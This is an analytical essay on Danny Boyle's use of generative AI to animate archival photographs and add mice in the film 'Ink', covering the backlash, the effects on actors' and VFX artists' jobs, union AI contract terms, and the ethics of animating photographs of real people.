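The first job is to choose among several generated versions of each shot. LBB's *Tsukiji Memory A One Man Production Exploring the Lengths of AI Possibilities* features an interview with a filmmaker who animated still images with Kling, a commercial image-to-video tool. He made two to five animations for each shot, then edited and colour-graded the film in ordinary post-production software. At that rate, six five-second shots would require 12 to 30 clips, though a demanding director could ask for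 many more.

The next step is to repair the clip. Faces tend to look less like the original person as a clip goes on, so an editor can cut away before the change is noticeable. An artist can keep the background from the original photograph and use only the generated head, so that the wall behind it doesn't ripple. If one eye looks wrong for six frames, the artist can paint over it or copy the eye from another version.

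The grain in a photograph is a fixed pattern, but in film footage it changes with every frame. If the model treats the grain as part of the face, the specks may move with the skin. To prevent this, an artist can remove the grain before animating the photograph, then add new grain that varies between frames.

Period footage may also need flaws that the model won't produce by itself. Alibaba's team removed blurry videos and shaky amateur footage from *Wan*'s training material, so a model like that probably tends to produce clean, steady pictures. To pass as a 1960s newsreel, a clip may need grain, camera shake, dust and flickering light, and its blacks and greys have to match the shots on either side. In "Ink" this finishing work could also hide mistakes, because the film mixes real newsreel with deliberately grainy new footage.

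Some shots need much more of this than others. On Netflix's "The Eternaut", artists closely guided the generative AI, according to VFX Voice's *The Evolving Coexistence of Man Machine and the Art of VFX*. The magazine belongs to the effects industry's professional society, which has an interest in stressing the artists' part, but its account fits how these tools work. An artist may generate a clip in minutes and then spend days matching it to the rest of a film.

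## Who objected, and how large was the backlash?

The only reported confrontation between Boyle and people who disliked his use of AI took place on 15 September 2026, after a screening of "Ink" at the Toronto International Film Festival. The rest of the documented backlash is a few critical articles and reviews, although several headlines made it sound much bigger.

### The Toronto session

After the screening, Boyle sat on a panel with Guy Pearce and Jack O'Connell, and a festival employee took questions from the audience. Tara Deschamps of the news agency The Canadian Press covered the session in *Director Danny Boyle defends use of AI in new film 'Ink'* (2026), published by BNN Bloomberg.

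When an audience member asked Boyle about his use of AI, he replied that the production tried to be responsible and "make sure that no actors were out of work because of it", and that it would always employ actors if it used some AI. Piwoński (2026), in *Na festiwalu w Toronto Danny Boyle został mocno skrytykowany* ("Danny Boyle was heavily criticised at the Toronto festival"), also quoted him, in Polish translation, as saying that the production used a small amount of AI and that AI is one of the tools of visual effects. Boyle said the wider question of AI's place in society and in his profession was "a huge and complicated one" that the panel probably couldn't go into.

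Some of the audience jeered. As Boyle finished his answer, someone shouted that he should never use AI in a film again, and the moderator then ended the questions.

Accounts of the shout differ. Zee, a critic who was in the room, quoted it as "I love you but never do that shit again". Piwoński, who relied on a report by the film blog World of Reel, gave only the second half, in translation. Zee's first-hand version is probably more reliable. The first half changes the tone quite a lot, making the shout sound like it came from a disappointed fan.

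Only Deschamps reports jeers. Zee and Piwoński mention nothing from the crowd except the shout. Deschamps had no obvious reason to invent the jeers, but "some in the audience" could mean five people or fifty, and none of the three accounts gives a number or points to a video.

It's also unclear whether the shout ended the session, since nobody quotes the moderator giving a reason. Zee wrote that the moderator stopped "abruptly" and thanked everyone for coming, which suggests the moderator wanted to escape an awkward moment. But Boyle was already finishing his answer, and the session may have been near its end.

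Boyle offered reassurance about actors, but the film used AI to animate photographs for a montage and add mice to another scene, which is normally work for effects artists. He also could have explained why he used AI in his own film, although a few minutes after a screening was too little time to discuss its future in society. Deschamps noted that he didn't give a reason, and Zee thought he "sort of avoided the question".

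### The written criticism

GamesRadar+ published one of the earliest critical articles, by Jordan Farley, on 7 September, two days after the Vanity Fair interview became public. Farley asked why Boyle couldn't have hired effects artists to animate the photographs and build the mice. Boyle had said that filmmakers should pay actors whom they replace with AI, so Farley asked whether anyone had paid the effects artists too, and added, "I'm betting not."

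That bet is a guess that assumes the AI replaced particular artists, which nobody has shown. But the question is reasonable, since Boyle's condition about pay covered only actors. Farley also called Boyle's view "a disappointing position for a trailblazing British filmmaker" and suggested that a third "28 Years Later" film full of generative AI, which Boyle had not proposed making, might be better left unmade.

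The most dramatic report came five days later from the celebrity news site RadarOnline. Tinney (2026), in *Danny Boyle Slammed After Revealing AI Use in His New Movie*, wrote that Boyle was facing "savage criticism". The article's criticism comes from one unnamed "film industry source" and is fairly mild. The source said that nobody was suggesting 30 seconds made "Ink" an AI movie, and that Boyle's position was "more nuanced than simply being pro- or anti-AI". Much of the rest was about what critics "will ask" and what "opponents fear". The article is weak evidence of a backlash because readers can't tell who the source is or whether the source had spoken to any of these opponents.

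Zee's review, published the day after the Toronto session, is more personal. Zee admired Boyle's work with small budgets and unusual methods, including shooting parts of "Ink" on an iPhone, and for that reason found the use of AI "heartbreaking". Zee also found it odd that a film so critical of the news media should use a technology that spreads misinformation. "Ink" ends with a montage about the state of the media after The Sun's success, and according to a notice in the film, the filmmakers were prevented from using footage from Fox News, the American channel that Murdoch's company owns.

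Zee also admitted to not noticing the AI while watching, and to having forgotten the earlier controversy until the question session. That counts against the idea that the AI spoiled the film for audiences, but it supports Zee's worry that people can't tell when they are looking at AI.

The British review site One Mann's Movies gave the film four stars out of five on 15 October, after the London Film Festival, but asked of the AI, "WHY bother?" The reviewer could understand using AI to show something impossible, but plenty of films have cast a lookalike actress as the "famous lady" in question, presumably Margaret Thatcher, and a production could license real footage of the Kray twins. This practical objection would apply even if the AI had harmed nobody. It is weaker for the mice, since real ones would be hard to direct.

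The same review reports that the end credits list the lady and the Krays as created by AI. If so, the credits would establish who is in the animated photographs. However, the reviewer missed this credit and heard about it secondhand, and also heard that the mice were "CGI", so the information may be unreliable.

On 3 November, Brian Eggert of Deep Focus Review called the AI a "financially motivated shortcut". He found this ironic in a film about how the pursuit of profit degraded the press, and thought it invited accusations of hypocrisy. Unlike the complaint that Boyle had warned about AI in Venice, Eggert's criticism depends on the production having used AI to save money, which Boyle has not said.

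### Did anyone defend him?

Boyle remains the main defender of his decision. Some of the coverage sympathizes with him, but none of it makes a sustained argument that using AI was right for this film. Dark Horizons praised his honesty, writing that he was "straight up about it". One Mann's Movies thought wider use of AI was inevitable, and told people worried about filmmakers' jobs to wake up because AI was coming for nearly everyone's. Even if that prediction is correct, it doesn't show that a director should use AI.

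Piwoński criticised the reaction instead of defending the film, warning that filmmakers may hide their use of AI if any disclosure can start an argument that goes well beyond how a production used it. The concern is sensible, because Boyle got into trouble partly by answering a question openly. It's a reason for critics to treat honest filmmakers fairly, but they can still object to the AI.

### Who raised which objection

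People who dislike the AI in "Ink" have different reasons. The table lists each objection and who made it about this film.

| Objection | Who raised it about "Ink" |
|---|---|
| It took work from effects artists | GamesRadar+; the unnamed source in Tinney said critics would ask about this |
| Developers trained the software on artists' work without consent | Nobody in the coverage cited here |
| Small uses make AI seem normal | The unnamed source in Tinney, describing other people's fears |
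| Generated footage adds to misinformation or falsifies the past | Zee, about misinformation in general |
| It looks bad | Little White Lies, about Thatcher |
| It is disappointing from this director | GamesRadar+; Zee; the source in Tinney; apparently the person who shouted in Toronto |
| It is hypocritical | Eggert; the source in Tinney came close to saying so |
| It was unnecessary | One Mann's Movies |

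The people who jeered don't appear in the table because nobody recorded their reasons. They could have held any of these views or just disliked Boyle's answer.

If better software had made the shot of Thatcher flawless, the complaint about its appearance would have disappeared, but the worry about misleading viewers would have grown. The objections about lost work and consent would have remained.

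### The training-data argument

Critics of "Ink" surprisingly did not raise the argument about training data, which is among the most common objections to generative AI in the arts. Directors Notes, a website about independent film, made that argument in an article that wasn't about Boyle, describing AI tools as "surreptitiously slurping up" filmmakers' work, locking it inside companies' models and then trying to sell it back to the filmmakers or to their clients.

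Applied to "Ink", the argument would be that image-to-video models learn from existing videos, and many of the people who made those videos neither agreed to this nor were paid for it. The developer sells the resulting software, which can then compete with them for work. A production that uses the software would therefore benefit from unpaid labour, and if it pays for the software, it would also reward the company that took the videos.

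The argument would apply even if nobody lost a job on "Ink" and Boyle had hired a dozen effects artists to supervise the mice, so his promise to employ actors doesn't answer it.

Someone who is happy for students to learn from their films could still reasonably object to a company training a model on them. An animator can do only one person's work, whereas a company can sell a trained model to thousands of productions at once. A common reply is that people learn from other people's work too. An animator who studies hundreds of films doesn't ask each director for permission, and a generated mouse needn't copy any particular mouse in the training videos. This shows that learning from existing work isn't always wrong, but it doesn't answer the objection about scale.

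A better reply for Boyle would be that the argument depends on which software the production used. Some developers say they train their models only on material they own or have licensed. If the team on "Ink" used such a model, most of the objection would fail, though it might still be unclear whether the individual artists understood what they were licensing. The objection would apply in full if the model was trained on videos collected from the internet without permission. The production could largely settle the matter by naming the tool.

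The small amount of footage is only a partial defense. Thirty seconds probably earned the software company very little, so the production contributed little to any wrong. But buying one stolen bicycle isn't acceptable just because the thief sells hundreds. If the training was wrong, using less of the result reduces the harm but doesn't make using it acceptable.

### The normalisation argument

The unnamed source in Tinney said that opponents fear "normalization starts with precisely these apparently minor uses". On this view, a few seconds of mice may be harmless in themselves, but they make the next use easier to accept. A producer could point out that few people minded when Danny Boyle did it, then use AI for two minutes of a film, and the next film could use it for ten. Each increase would be too small to be worth a fight, so people who worry about the eventual result have to object early.

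Small uses of AI can add up, even if each director could truthfully call the amount tiny. If 300 productions each generated 30 seconds of footage, the total would be two and a half hours, which is longer than "Ink" itself.

One reply to the backlash is that AI was already normal. Netflix had counted roughly 300 titles made with some generative AI before "Ink" premiered, so the protest about Boyle's mice came far too late to count as an early objection. Critics can answer that most of those uses attracted little attention, while Boyle is famous for inventive filmmaking and can make the technology respectable. The source in Tinney's article made a similar point when explaining why people would be disappointed in him. That answer is fair, but it depends on other filmmakers following his example, and none of the coverage cited here names one who has.

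Another reply is that filmmakers can accept a small use and refuse a larger one. Boyle drew such a line when he said he wouldn't use AI in place of an actor. The history of CGI partly supports both sides. Filmmakers went from a few computer-generated shots to whole computer-generated films, and many model makers lost work. But audiences still watch films with human actors and real locations, and CGI created many of the jobs that people now want to protect from AI.

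The normalisation argument plausibly describes how an industry's habits change, but it is a weak complaint about "Ink", which is a small part of a change that was already well under way. The row may even have worked against normalisation by warning other directors that half a minute of AI can take over a question session. If they respond by hiding their use of AI, as Piwoński fears, it could become normal without audiences having a chance to object.

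### How large was it?

In the coverage cited here, five outlets published criticism in their own voice. GamesRadar+, Zee, One Mann's Movies and Eggert questioned the decision to use AI, while Little White Lies criticised how one shot looked. The only other documented objections came from one unnamed source, one person who shouted and an unknown number who jeered. The backlash was real, but calling it "savage criticism" is an exaggeration.

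None of these reports quotes a union, a guild, Netflix, Studiocanal or another director about the AI in "Ink". Pearce and O'Connell were on stage in Toronto, but the reports include no comment from them about it. Guillermo del Toro told the American broadcaster NPR that he would never be interested in generative AI, according to an article on the Goldsmiths, University of London website, but he was speaking about himself, not Boyle.

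For comparison, audience members at the 2026 Annecy animation festival in France disrupted the premiere of Hisko Hulsing's short film "Danse Macabre" because it used AI-assisted techniques. Cartoon Brew's *Annecy Defends Hisko Hulsing After AI Protest Disrupts ‘Danse Macabre’ Premiere* reported that the festival's artistic director, Marcel Jean, publicly condemned the demonstrations while acknowledging animators' concerns. In Toronto, the interruption came after the film, and the coverage doesn't mention a statement from the festival.

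In January 2026, the director Darren Aronofsky released a trailer for "On This Day… 1776", an AI-generated series about the American Revolutionary War. The Poke's *The preview of Darren Aronofsky’s AI-generated Revolutionary War series had the internet* (2026) collected 24 reactions under a headline describing people as "up in arms". Daily Dot also reported a backlash and noted that Aronofsky had apparently hired voice actors from the performers' union SAG. Hiring actors evidently didn't satisfy those critics, which may help explain why Boyle's promise to do so was poorly received in Toronto.

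One would expect a bigger reaction to the Aronofsky series, since AI made the pictures throughout and not just for 30 seconds. The comparison is rough, however, because a website can find 24 angry posts on almost any topic. No outlet cited here published a poll, a petition or a count of posts about "Ink".

The reaction on social media may have been much larger than the articles suggest. Vanity Fair posted the interview on X, where anyone could reply. Piwoński wrote that AI quickly dominated discussion of the film, and One Mann's Movies described "a whole lot of furore". Both were closer to the discussion than someone counting articles afterwards, but neither gave figures.

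By October, critics still discussed the AI controversy, but it no longer dominated their reviews. One Mann's Movies described a very mixed response among people leaving the London press screening, "and not just because of the AI controversy". One of them disliked the film for being too much like Guy Ritchie's work. Flickering Myth's *2026 BFI London Film Festival Review*, from 14 October, doesn't mention AI. It praises the inventive editing and use of archive footage, but criticises Boyle for being too reverential towards Murdoch and Lamb.

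Eggert's review of 3 November is the latest criticism of the AI in these sources. None of the sources reports a second disrupted screening. Most people had not yet been able to see the film.

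## Did the AI take work from actors or visual effects artists?

Boyle's assurances about jobs covered only actors, and they set two different standards. At Telluride he said a director could replace an actor with software as long as the actor was paid. In Toronto he suggested that the actor should get the job, saying "we would always employ actors", according to *Danny Boyle 'very responsible' about use of AI*. BNN Bloomberg reported more broadly that he had considered potential job losses before using the technology, but did not quote him on effects artists.

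It's hard to tell whether "Ink" met the Toronto standard, because Boyle didn't say which actors he meant. If he meant only that the film has a cast, the same is true of nearly every drama. He would have had a good answer for the audience if an actor had performed the movements that the software then gave to a photograph, but he didn't mention such an actor.

Boyle also called AI "one of the tools they use in the VFX". "They" presumably means effects artists, so some of them may have been paid for the AI shots, though possibly less than if they had made the shots another way.

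### How else could the production have made the shots?

Whether anyone lost work depends on what the production would have done without AI, because each of its several options would have paid different people.

| Without AI, the production could have... | It would have paid... |
|---|---|
| Filmed lookalike actors in period style | The actors, the camera crew, and costume, hair and make-up staff |
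| Licensed existing newsreel | The archive that owns it, and a researcher to find it |
| Animated the photographs by hand | Effects artists, and whoever owns the photographs |
| Built CGI mice | Artists who model, animate and light them and fit them into the shot |
| Filmed trained mice | An animal handler and the crew, and perhaps an artist to tidy up the shot |
| Shown the photographs without movement | Whoever owns the photographs |
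| Left the mice out | Nobody |

Someone still had to run the software for the AI shots, choose among the clips and fit them into the film. To use invented figures, if this took an effects artist four days for one photograph and animating it by hand would have taken ten, artists lost six days' work. But if the production would otherwise have licensed a newsreel or hired a lookalike, artists gained four days' work. In the first case an archive lost a fee, and in the second an actress lost perhaps one day's filming.

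The production's records could show which of these happened, but productions normally keep them private. Effects companies usually price their work shot by shot, so an early quote for CGI mice would be strong evidence that AI replaced that job. A casting list that included a Thatcher lookalike would be just as useful, and timesheets would show how long the AI shots took.

The mice are more likely than the photographs to have taken work from effects artists, because Boyle had usually used CGI for animals since PETA's complaint. The photographs are harder to judge. "Ink" already contains newsreel, so more of it would have suited the film, but archives don't always have the right moment and owners can refuse permission. If the production had hired lookalikes for Thatcher and both Kray twins, each would probably have filmed for only a day or two to appear for a few seconds in a montage.

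### What does the American actors' contract protect?

The film and television contract between the American performers' union, SAG-AFTRA, and the major studios has the most detailed published rules on AI and actors. It's unclear whether that contract applied to any of the cast of "Ink", a British production shot in London. It is still useful for assessing Boyle's promises because it contains similar ones in enforceable terms.

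SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023) sets out rules for a digital replica made with an actor whom the producer has hired. The producer must give the actor a reasonably specific description of how it will use the replica and get the actor's consent. If the replica performs scenes that the actor would otherwise have performed in person, the producer must estimate how many days the actor would have worked and pay for them. An actor hired for one day whose replica does another four days' work would normally get five days' pay. There are exceptions, such as when the actor's existing fee would have covered the extra days. These rules are close to what Boyle proposed at Telluride.

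The contract also covers replicas of people the producer did not hire, which it calls "independently created digital replicas." This provision is more relevant to old photographs. The producer must get the person's consent and negotiate a fee. If the person has died, consent must come from whoever controls the rights, and if nobody can identify or find that rights holder, the union decides.

However, these rules would probably not reach the photographs in "Ink", even if the contract applied to the film:

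- They protect a "natural performer", and Thatcher and the Krays weren't known as performers.
- The replica has to play a character and not appear as the person it depicts. An animated photograph of Thatcher shows Thatcher as herself. If the film had used software to put Meryl Streep's face in the role, as in "The Iron Lady" (2011), the rule would fit much better.
- Producers don't need consent for uses that the First Amendment, the American constitution's guarantee of free speech, protects. The contract gives docudramas and historical works as examples.

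The contract also has rules for "synthetic performers", which are AI-generated people who look real but aren't recognisable as any particular performer. A producer that wants to use one in place of a human actor must notify the union and offer to bargain. The rules are meant to protect actors who would have had the part, but they are written for invented people, so they don't seem to cover a lookalike who missed a day's work because software animated the real Thatcher. They also exclude non-human characters, so they wouldn't cover the mice.

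SAG-AFTRA members approved a new four-year contract on 4 June 2026, with 91.42 percent of votes in favour, according to the union's *Summer 2026* (2026). Only about 19 percent of eligible members voted, according to Dalton's Associated Press report, *Actors’ union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (2026), so about 17 percent of eligible members voted for the contract. It also covered pay and pensions, so the result doesn't show what members thought of the AI terms.

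The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), published before the vote, lists several changes:

- A replica of a hired actor gets the same protection when the producer makes it from ordinary footage without scanning the actor. This matters more as software gets better at copying a person from existing pictures.
- A producer that uses an independently created replica must pay at least the union's minimum daily rate for a performer. It also owes residuals, the further payments actors receive when a film is shown again or sold on, wherever a human performance would have earned them.
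- Producers agree to a principle "strongly favoring human performances", and say they don't intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value".

The last of these is closer to what Boyle said in Toronto, because it is about who gets the job as well as who gets paid. It's also vague, and TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reported that the two sides left "significant additional value" undefined. The union had been expected to ask producers to pay into a fund whenever they used a synthetic performer, a proposal nicknamed the "Tilly Tax" after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood, but the studios wouldn't accept it. Instead, a producer has to show that the synthetic performer adds something neither a human actor nor a replica of one could. If the two sides can't agree, the union can take the case to an arbitrator and seek more than an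 actor's fee in damages.

Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, expects the process to take about a month and thinks the uncertainty itself will put producers off. That's plausible for a leading role, where a delay could hold up a whole shoot. The uncertainty would do less to protect small parts, which AI could most easily fill, unless the union is willing to fight over a single day's work.

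The agents' summary is an excerpt, but nothing in it changes the exception for docudramas or extends the rules to politicians' photographs. The new terms also took effect on 1 July 2026, more than seven months after the production started filming "Ink".

### What have British actors won?

Equity, the British performers' union, was still negotiating while the production shot the film. It had asked its film and television members whether they would refuse to let producers scan their bodies and faces on set. Screen Daily reported in December 2025 that 75 percent of the 7,746 eligible performers voted, and 99 percent of those said yes. The ballot was indicative, so it tested members' willingness to refuse but did not authorise them to do so.

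Equity reached a deal with Pact, the trade body for British producers, in November 2026. Members had until 30 November to vote on it, according to *Equity secures AI protections for performers* (Creamer, 2026). Besides AI protections, the offer included higher fees and rules on auditions and harassment. If members accepted it, the deal will run from January 2027 to the end of 2029, too late to have governed the making of "Ink".

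Equity's public summary doesn't give the detailed AI terms, but EconoTimes' *UK Equity Members Covered by Pact Film and TV Deals to Vote* (2026) does, based on a report in The Guardian. Producers would have to pay performers for the use of their digital replicas and get permission for each project. Cedar News' *Actors in UK to get more rights over their ‘digital replicas’* (2026) contrasted this with "blanket consent", under which an actor could sign away a replica for any future use. Producers also couldn't use a replica during a strike if that use required the performer's consent.

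Equity's general secretary, Paul Fleming, called the union's AI protections for performers "the best AI provisions in the business". On consent, at least, Britain seems to be catching up with the United States, where SAG-AFTRA's *Digital Replicas 101*, a guide to the 2023 contract, already said that producers could not obtain blanket consent from actors. C21Media's *Union Equity secures UK-first AI protections for performers* (2026) repeated Equity's claim that its protections were the first collective ones on AI in British film and television. But EconoTimes noted that in June, Equity had announced a separate agreement with AI terms for programmes commissioned by the Welsh-language broadcaster S4C. Equity may have meant that the protections were the first to cover the whole of Britain.

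The union had asked producers to get informed consent before using performances to train AI, but it told members that the offer contains no explicit protection on this, EconoTimes reported.

As reported, the deal protects performers from misuse of their own replicas. It would help O'Connell if a producer wanted to reuse a copy of his face in another film. It doesn't appear to cover a photograph of a dead politician, or to help a lookalike a producer decided not to hire.

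### Where does that leave effects artists?

Neither of the actors' union agreements is meant to protect effects artists. The Equity offer covers featured performers and stunt work. The SAG-AFTRA contract mentions effects mainly as technology that producers already use, and its 2023 definition of generative AI excludes established "CGI and VFX" tools so that producers can keep using them.

Effects artists are also harder to protect in this way. A production hires actors directly, so a union can bargain with producers about who appears on screen. But the production usually buys effects from a separate company, which employs the artists or hires freelancers. If the production decides to generate some mice with AI, it may order less from that company. In that case, no artist has been sacked from the film, and nobody has an obvious claim to the lost days of work.

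The Animation Guild, which represents workers in a related field in the Los Angeles area, reached a three-year deal with "notification and consultation provisions" on AI, according to Vitrina's *Animation Guild and Studios Strike Tentative Agreement for Future Collaboration*. Employers have to tell workers about their use of AI and discuss it with them, which gives workers a chance to object before a decision is final. This is much weaker than the consent that actors have over their replicas. The guild's contract would not cover artists working on a London production.

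Effects workers have started to organise. Those employed directly by Marvel voted in 2023 to join IATSE, the American union for behind-the-camera workers, which also includes the Animation Guild. In Britain, the union Bectu represents effects artists. An employer's contract or ordinary employment law may therefore protect effects artists, but this varies by company.

The difference between actors and artists also appears in how executives talk about AI. In an article excerpted by Longreads, Michael Burns of the American film company Lionsgate imagined using AI to turn one of its action films into anime, a Japanese style of animation. "Three hours later, I'll have the movie," Burns said, adding that Lionsgate would have to pay the actors and others with rights in the film. Animators would normally do that conversion, but Lionsgate wouldn't have to pay them because they would have no rights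 in a film they hadn't worked on.

The 2026 SAG-AFTRA contract contains a similar imbalance. A producer that sells footage to an outside company for training a commercial AI system must notify the actors' union and, if asked, discuss payment. The same footage may contain months of effects artists' work, but the clause covers performances, so it gives those artists no part in the discussion.

### Are effects jobs disappearing because of AI?

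One often-quoted kind of evidence compares employment before and after ChatGPT. Wilkins (2026), in *Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows*, reported an analysis that found the United States had lost 200,000 creative and media jobs since ChatGPT came out in 2022. That figure covers many occupations besides visual effects, and it doesn't show how many of the losses AI caused.

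A count of job losses that starts in 2022 would include those that followed the 2023 strikes by Hollywood's actors and writers, whether or not AI contributed to them. Effects artists weren't on strike, but they soon had less work when filming stopped. Technicolor, which owned the effects company MPC, collapsed in early 2025 and put thousands of people out of work. Its management blamed a slowdown in orders after the writers' strike, among other problems.

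Effects work also moves between countries. Governments offer tax incentives to attract it, and effects companies open studios where the incentives are generous or wages are low. *Animation And VFX Leaders Discuss AI And Jobs At View Conference* (Lang, 2026) reports that executives at a conference in October 2026 discussed both tax incentives and whether they could protect their workforces. If a company moves 100 jobs from London to Montreal, British employment falls by 100 but the number of effects jobs worldwide stays the same. A British artist who can't move still loses the job, but not because of AI.

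National employment totals can also hide losses in a single profession. British film, high-end television and video games employ more than 200,000 people, according to the British Film Institute's *AI in the screen sector and beyond*. Suppose that 10,000 of them were effects artists and that AI eliminated a fifth of their jobs. The loss would be disastrous for the profession but would reduce the total by only 1 percent, and new jobs in video games could offset it.

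A better test would compare similar workers who differ in how much of their job AI can do. Cutting an actor out of the background frame by frame is easier to automate than supervising a whole sequence. If companies in the same city hired far fewer people to cut out actors but about as many supervisors as before, AI would be a more likely explanation than the strikes, which should have reduced hiring for both. Even then, a researcher would need to rule out that companies had moved the simpler work abroad, as they did for years before generative AI.

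The BFI's main study of generative AI combined existing data with interviews and industry surveys. These methods can show what companies are doing and what people expect, but an executive may expect to need fewer artists without having dismissed any. *L'IA promet de transformer vos films et séries* (Grumiaux, 2026) reports that studios have begun to count what AI saves them on effects. These savings don't measure lost work either. Some of the money would probably have gone to artists, but studios can also save by finishing sooner or shooting for fewer days, and they may spend what they save on more effects.

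### Could cheaper effects create work?

Defenders of AI argue that when effects cost less, filmmakers order more of them, including shots they could not have afforded before. Cherbetji (2026), in *why AI orchestration is vital for VFX studios using open-source models*, argued that automating repetitive tasks frees artists for more sophisticated work, at a time of strong demand. Cherbetji has an interest in that conclusion because he works for Foundry, which sells software to effects companies. But when computers made many effects cheaper in the past, films did come to use far more of them.

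Whether it happens again depends on how much demand grows. If a studio orders 100 shots and AI halves the time each one takes, the studio has to order 200 to keep the artists equally busy. If each shot takes a tenth of the time, as Netflix claimed for the building collapse in "The Eternaut", the studio has to order 1,000. Demand could plausibly double, but a tenfold increase is much harder to believe, because audiences have limited time to watch films and directors don't want effects in every shot.

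Even if the total amount of work stays the same, different people may do it. New artists often enter the industry and learn the craft through repetitive jobs. If software does most of those jobs, experienced artists could do well while beginners struggle to find a first job. Some of the money would also go to software companies instead of wages.

Burns gave a good example of the optimistic case, a film that would cost $10 million but look closer to a $100 million one. If nobody would have paid $100 million to make that film, AI makes it possible and some artists get work on it. But if cheaper films replace expensive ones that would have employed hundreds of artists, those artists lose out. A studio would be tempted to use AI in both ways.

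AI has also helped people make films about events they couldn't film. "Dreams of Violets", a 75-minute AI-generated docudrama, depicts the killing of Iranian civilians during the January 2026 protests, when a communications blackout made conventional filming impossible, according to Daily Maverick's *AI is disrupting the hallowed ground of filmmaking* (2026). It used no cameras, sets or actors. The directors might have been able to stage the drama abroad without AI, as Ali Abbasi did with "Holy Spider" (2022), an Iranian story he shot in Jordan. But that takes money and time, so the film might well not have existed without AI, or at least not so soon. If so, it took no work from actors.

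The argument could apply to the mice in "Ink". The film's budget was small, and a few mice are the sort of detail producers cut when money is tight. If CGI mice were too expensive, the AI ones took no job from an animator and may have given another artist a few days of finishing work. But Boyle hasn't said he used AI because of cost, so it's reasonable to suspect, though not established, that effects artists lost a little work on the mice.

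## Should a historical drama animate photographs of real people?

Even if the use of AI in "Ink" took no work away from anyone, critics can object to the animated photographs because they might mislead viewers. Boyle confirmed that the film contains such shots, and at least one critic identified Margaret Thatcher in them. Many viewers won't be able to tell that the movements of these real people are invented.

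### What changes when a photograph moves

A press photograph might record 1/125 of a second. If software turns it into a five-second clip at 24 frames a second, only one of the 120 frames shows what the camera recorded, and the software invented the movement in the other 119.

Photographs can also mislead, because photographers pose people and editors crop pictures or give them the wrong captions. But a photograph of Thatcher smiling at a colleague is good evidence that she smiled at that moment. If an animated version has her turn away, it seems to show that she was bored or annoyed. She may have been, but neither the photograph nor the software contains that information.

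How serious this is depends on the movement. Moving a camera across a still picture adds no gesture, and drifting cigarette smoke adds nothing a historian would care about. A blink is invented but harmless. A sneer, a nod or a few spoken words could change what viewers think of the person. Zee asked where filmmakers should draw the line with these tools. For photographs, a sensible line is between movement that means nothing and movement that viewers could take as evidence of someone's character or opinions. None of the reviews cited here describes what the people in the film's animated photographs do, so it's unclear which side of that line "Ink" is on.

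### How the shots appear in the film

Hollywood Authentic gives the best description of where the film uses animated photographs. Its critic saw "archival footage and AI-animated Getty images" in the fast-moving account of The Sun's rise, before Murdoch and Lamb attend the Press Council Awards. Getty Images licenses photographs and film. Little White Lies reported an AI-generated Thatcher much later, just before the film jumps forward in time near the end. If both critics are right, the film uses animated photographs in at least two places.

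They may also appear in the closing montage, but the evidence is weaker. Hollywood Authentic describes flickering images that run from the page three models and Thatcher through Princess Diana to Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Donald Trump, but doesn't identify any as AI.

These animated photographs can mislead viewers in a way that Guy Pearce's performance as Murdoch does not. Viewers see Pearce's own face in every scene, so they know they are watching an actor and won't take his gestures in the restaurant scene as a record of what Murdoch did in 1969. An animated photograph of Thatcher shows her own face, and viewers who see it between two pieces of real newsreel have good reason to assume that a news crew filmed it.

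The film's deliberately grainy look makes that mistake easier. Criterion's *Danny Boyle’s Ink* quotes Bilge Ebiri of Vulture, who admired the way the film mixes flashes of past and future with "visions of events that may or may not be real", though he wasn't writing about AI. Viewers who notice that uncertainty may become more careful about everything they see, but Zee watched the whole film without noticing the AI.

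### Could the shots become false evidence?

The authenticity argument against animated photographs is that they can mislead viewers. People expect the dialogue in a historical drama to be invented, but they take newsreel to be real archival footage, so they mistakenly trust an animated photograph that looks like newsreel. A disclosure in the end credits misses anyone who has already left, and a general disclosure doesn't identify the animated shots.

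A viewer of "Ink" might form a fairly minor false belief, probably that a camera once filmed Thatcher making a certain movement. Unless the movement is revealing, that belief would not harm her or anyone's understanding of the 1970s.

The damage to the real footage may be worse. Once viewers know that some of the archive in "Ink" is artificial, but not which parts, they have a reason to doubt all of it, including the newsreel that the film uses to show that these events happened. The AI credit that GamesRadar+ reported would largely solve this problem if it listed the artificial shots.

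Other people could also reuse the shots as real footage. Someone could post five seconds of Thatcher from "Ink" without the credits, and a hurried researcher might accept the clip as news footage. Staged scenes were reused this way long before AI. In "October" (1928), the Soviet director Sergei Eisenstein restaged the storming of the Winter Palace on a grander scale than the original, and later books and documentaries presented his images as pictures of the revolution.

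A deliberate hoaxer, however, has little need for Boyle's film. By 2026 anyone with a photograph of Thatcher and a commercial image-to-video tool could make a new clip that suited the hoax better. The more realistic danger is that someone will honestly mistake a shot from the film for real footage, since a professionally finished shot with convincing grain would fool people more easily than most clips online.

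### Does it matter that the dead can't consent?

Thatcher and the Kray twins were dead and could not consent to appear in "Ink", but the same is true of dead people portrayed in any historical drama. Few people think Meryl Streep needed Thatcher's permission to play her in "The Iron Lady". If a lack of consent alone made the animated photographs wrong, most historical dramas would be wrong too.

A critic therefore has to explain why animating someone's own face is worse than hiring an actor to imitate it. One answer is that an actor offers an interpretation, which viewers can reject, for example by deciding that Streep got Thatcher wrong. An animated photograph is harder to reject because it looks like the person's own behaviour. Relatives may also feel differently about seeing software move a parent's actual face than about seeing an actor play that parent.

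These reasons are stronger for some of the people depicted than for others. Thatcher was prime minister for 11 years and expected people to depict, mock and argue about her. The Krays courted photographers. "Ink" also tells the story of Muriel McKay, the wife of one of Murdoch's executives. Her kidnappers mistook her for Murdoch's wife and murdered her. She had done nothing to enter public life. Lucy Russell plays her, according to The Film Verdict, and none of the reviews cited here mentions an animated photograph of her. Animating a photograph of a murdered woman for a thriller would be much harder to defend than animating one of a prime minister.

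Lack of consent is thus a fairly weak objection to the shot of Thatcher, unless the animation shows her doing something degrading or politically misleading. It would be a strong objection if a filmmaker animated photographs of victims who were private individuals.

### Why would a drama be entitled to do this?

Boyle's defenders could point out that drama is openly invented and that "Ink" takes larger liberties than making a photograph move. Its leading woman, Jules Davies, is a composite of several journalists. In his RogerEbert.com review, which doesn't mention AI, the critic Matt Zoller Seitz objected that the film implies Murdoch distanced himself from Lamb because Lamb had gone too far. Seitz called this "not just historically incorrect but dishonest", since Murdoch kept Lamb for another 12 years and The Sun printed topless models until 2015.

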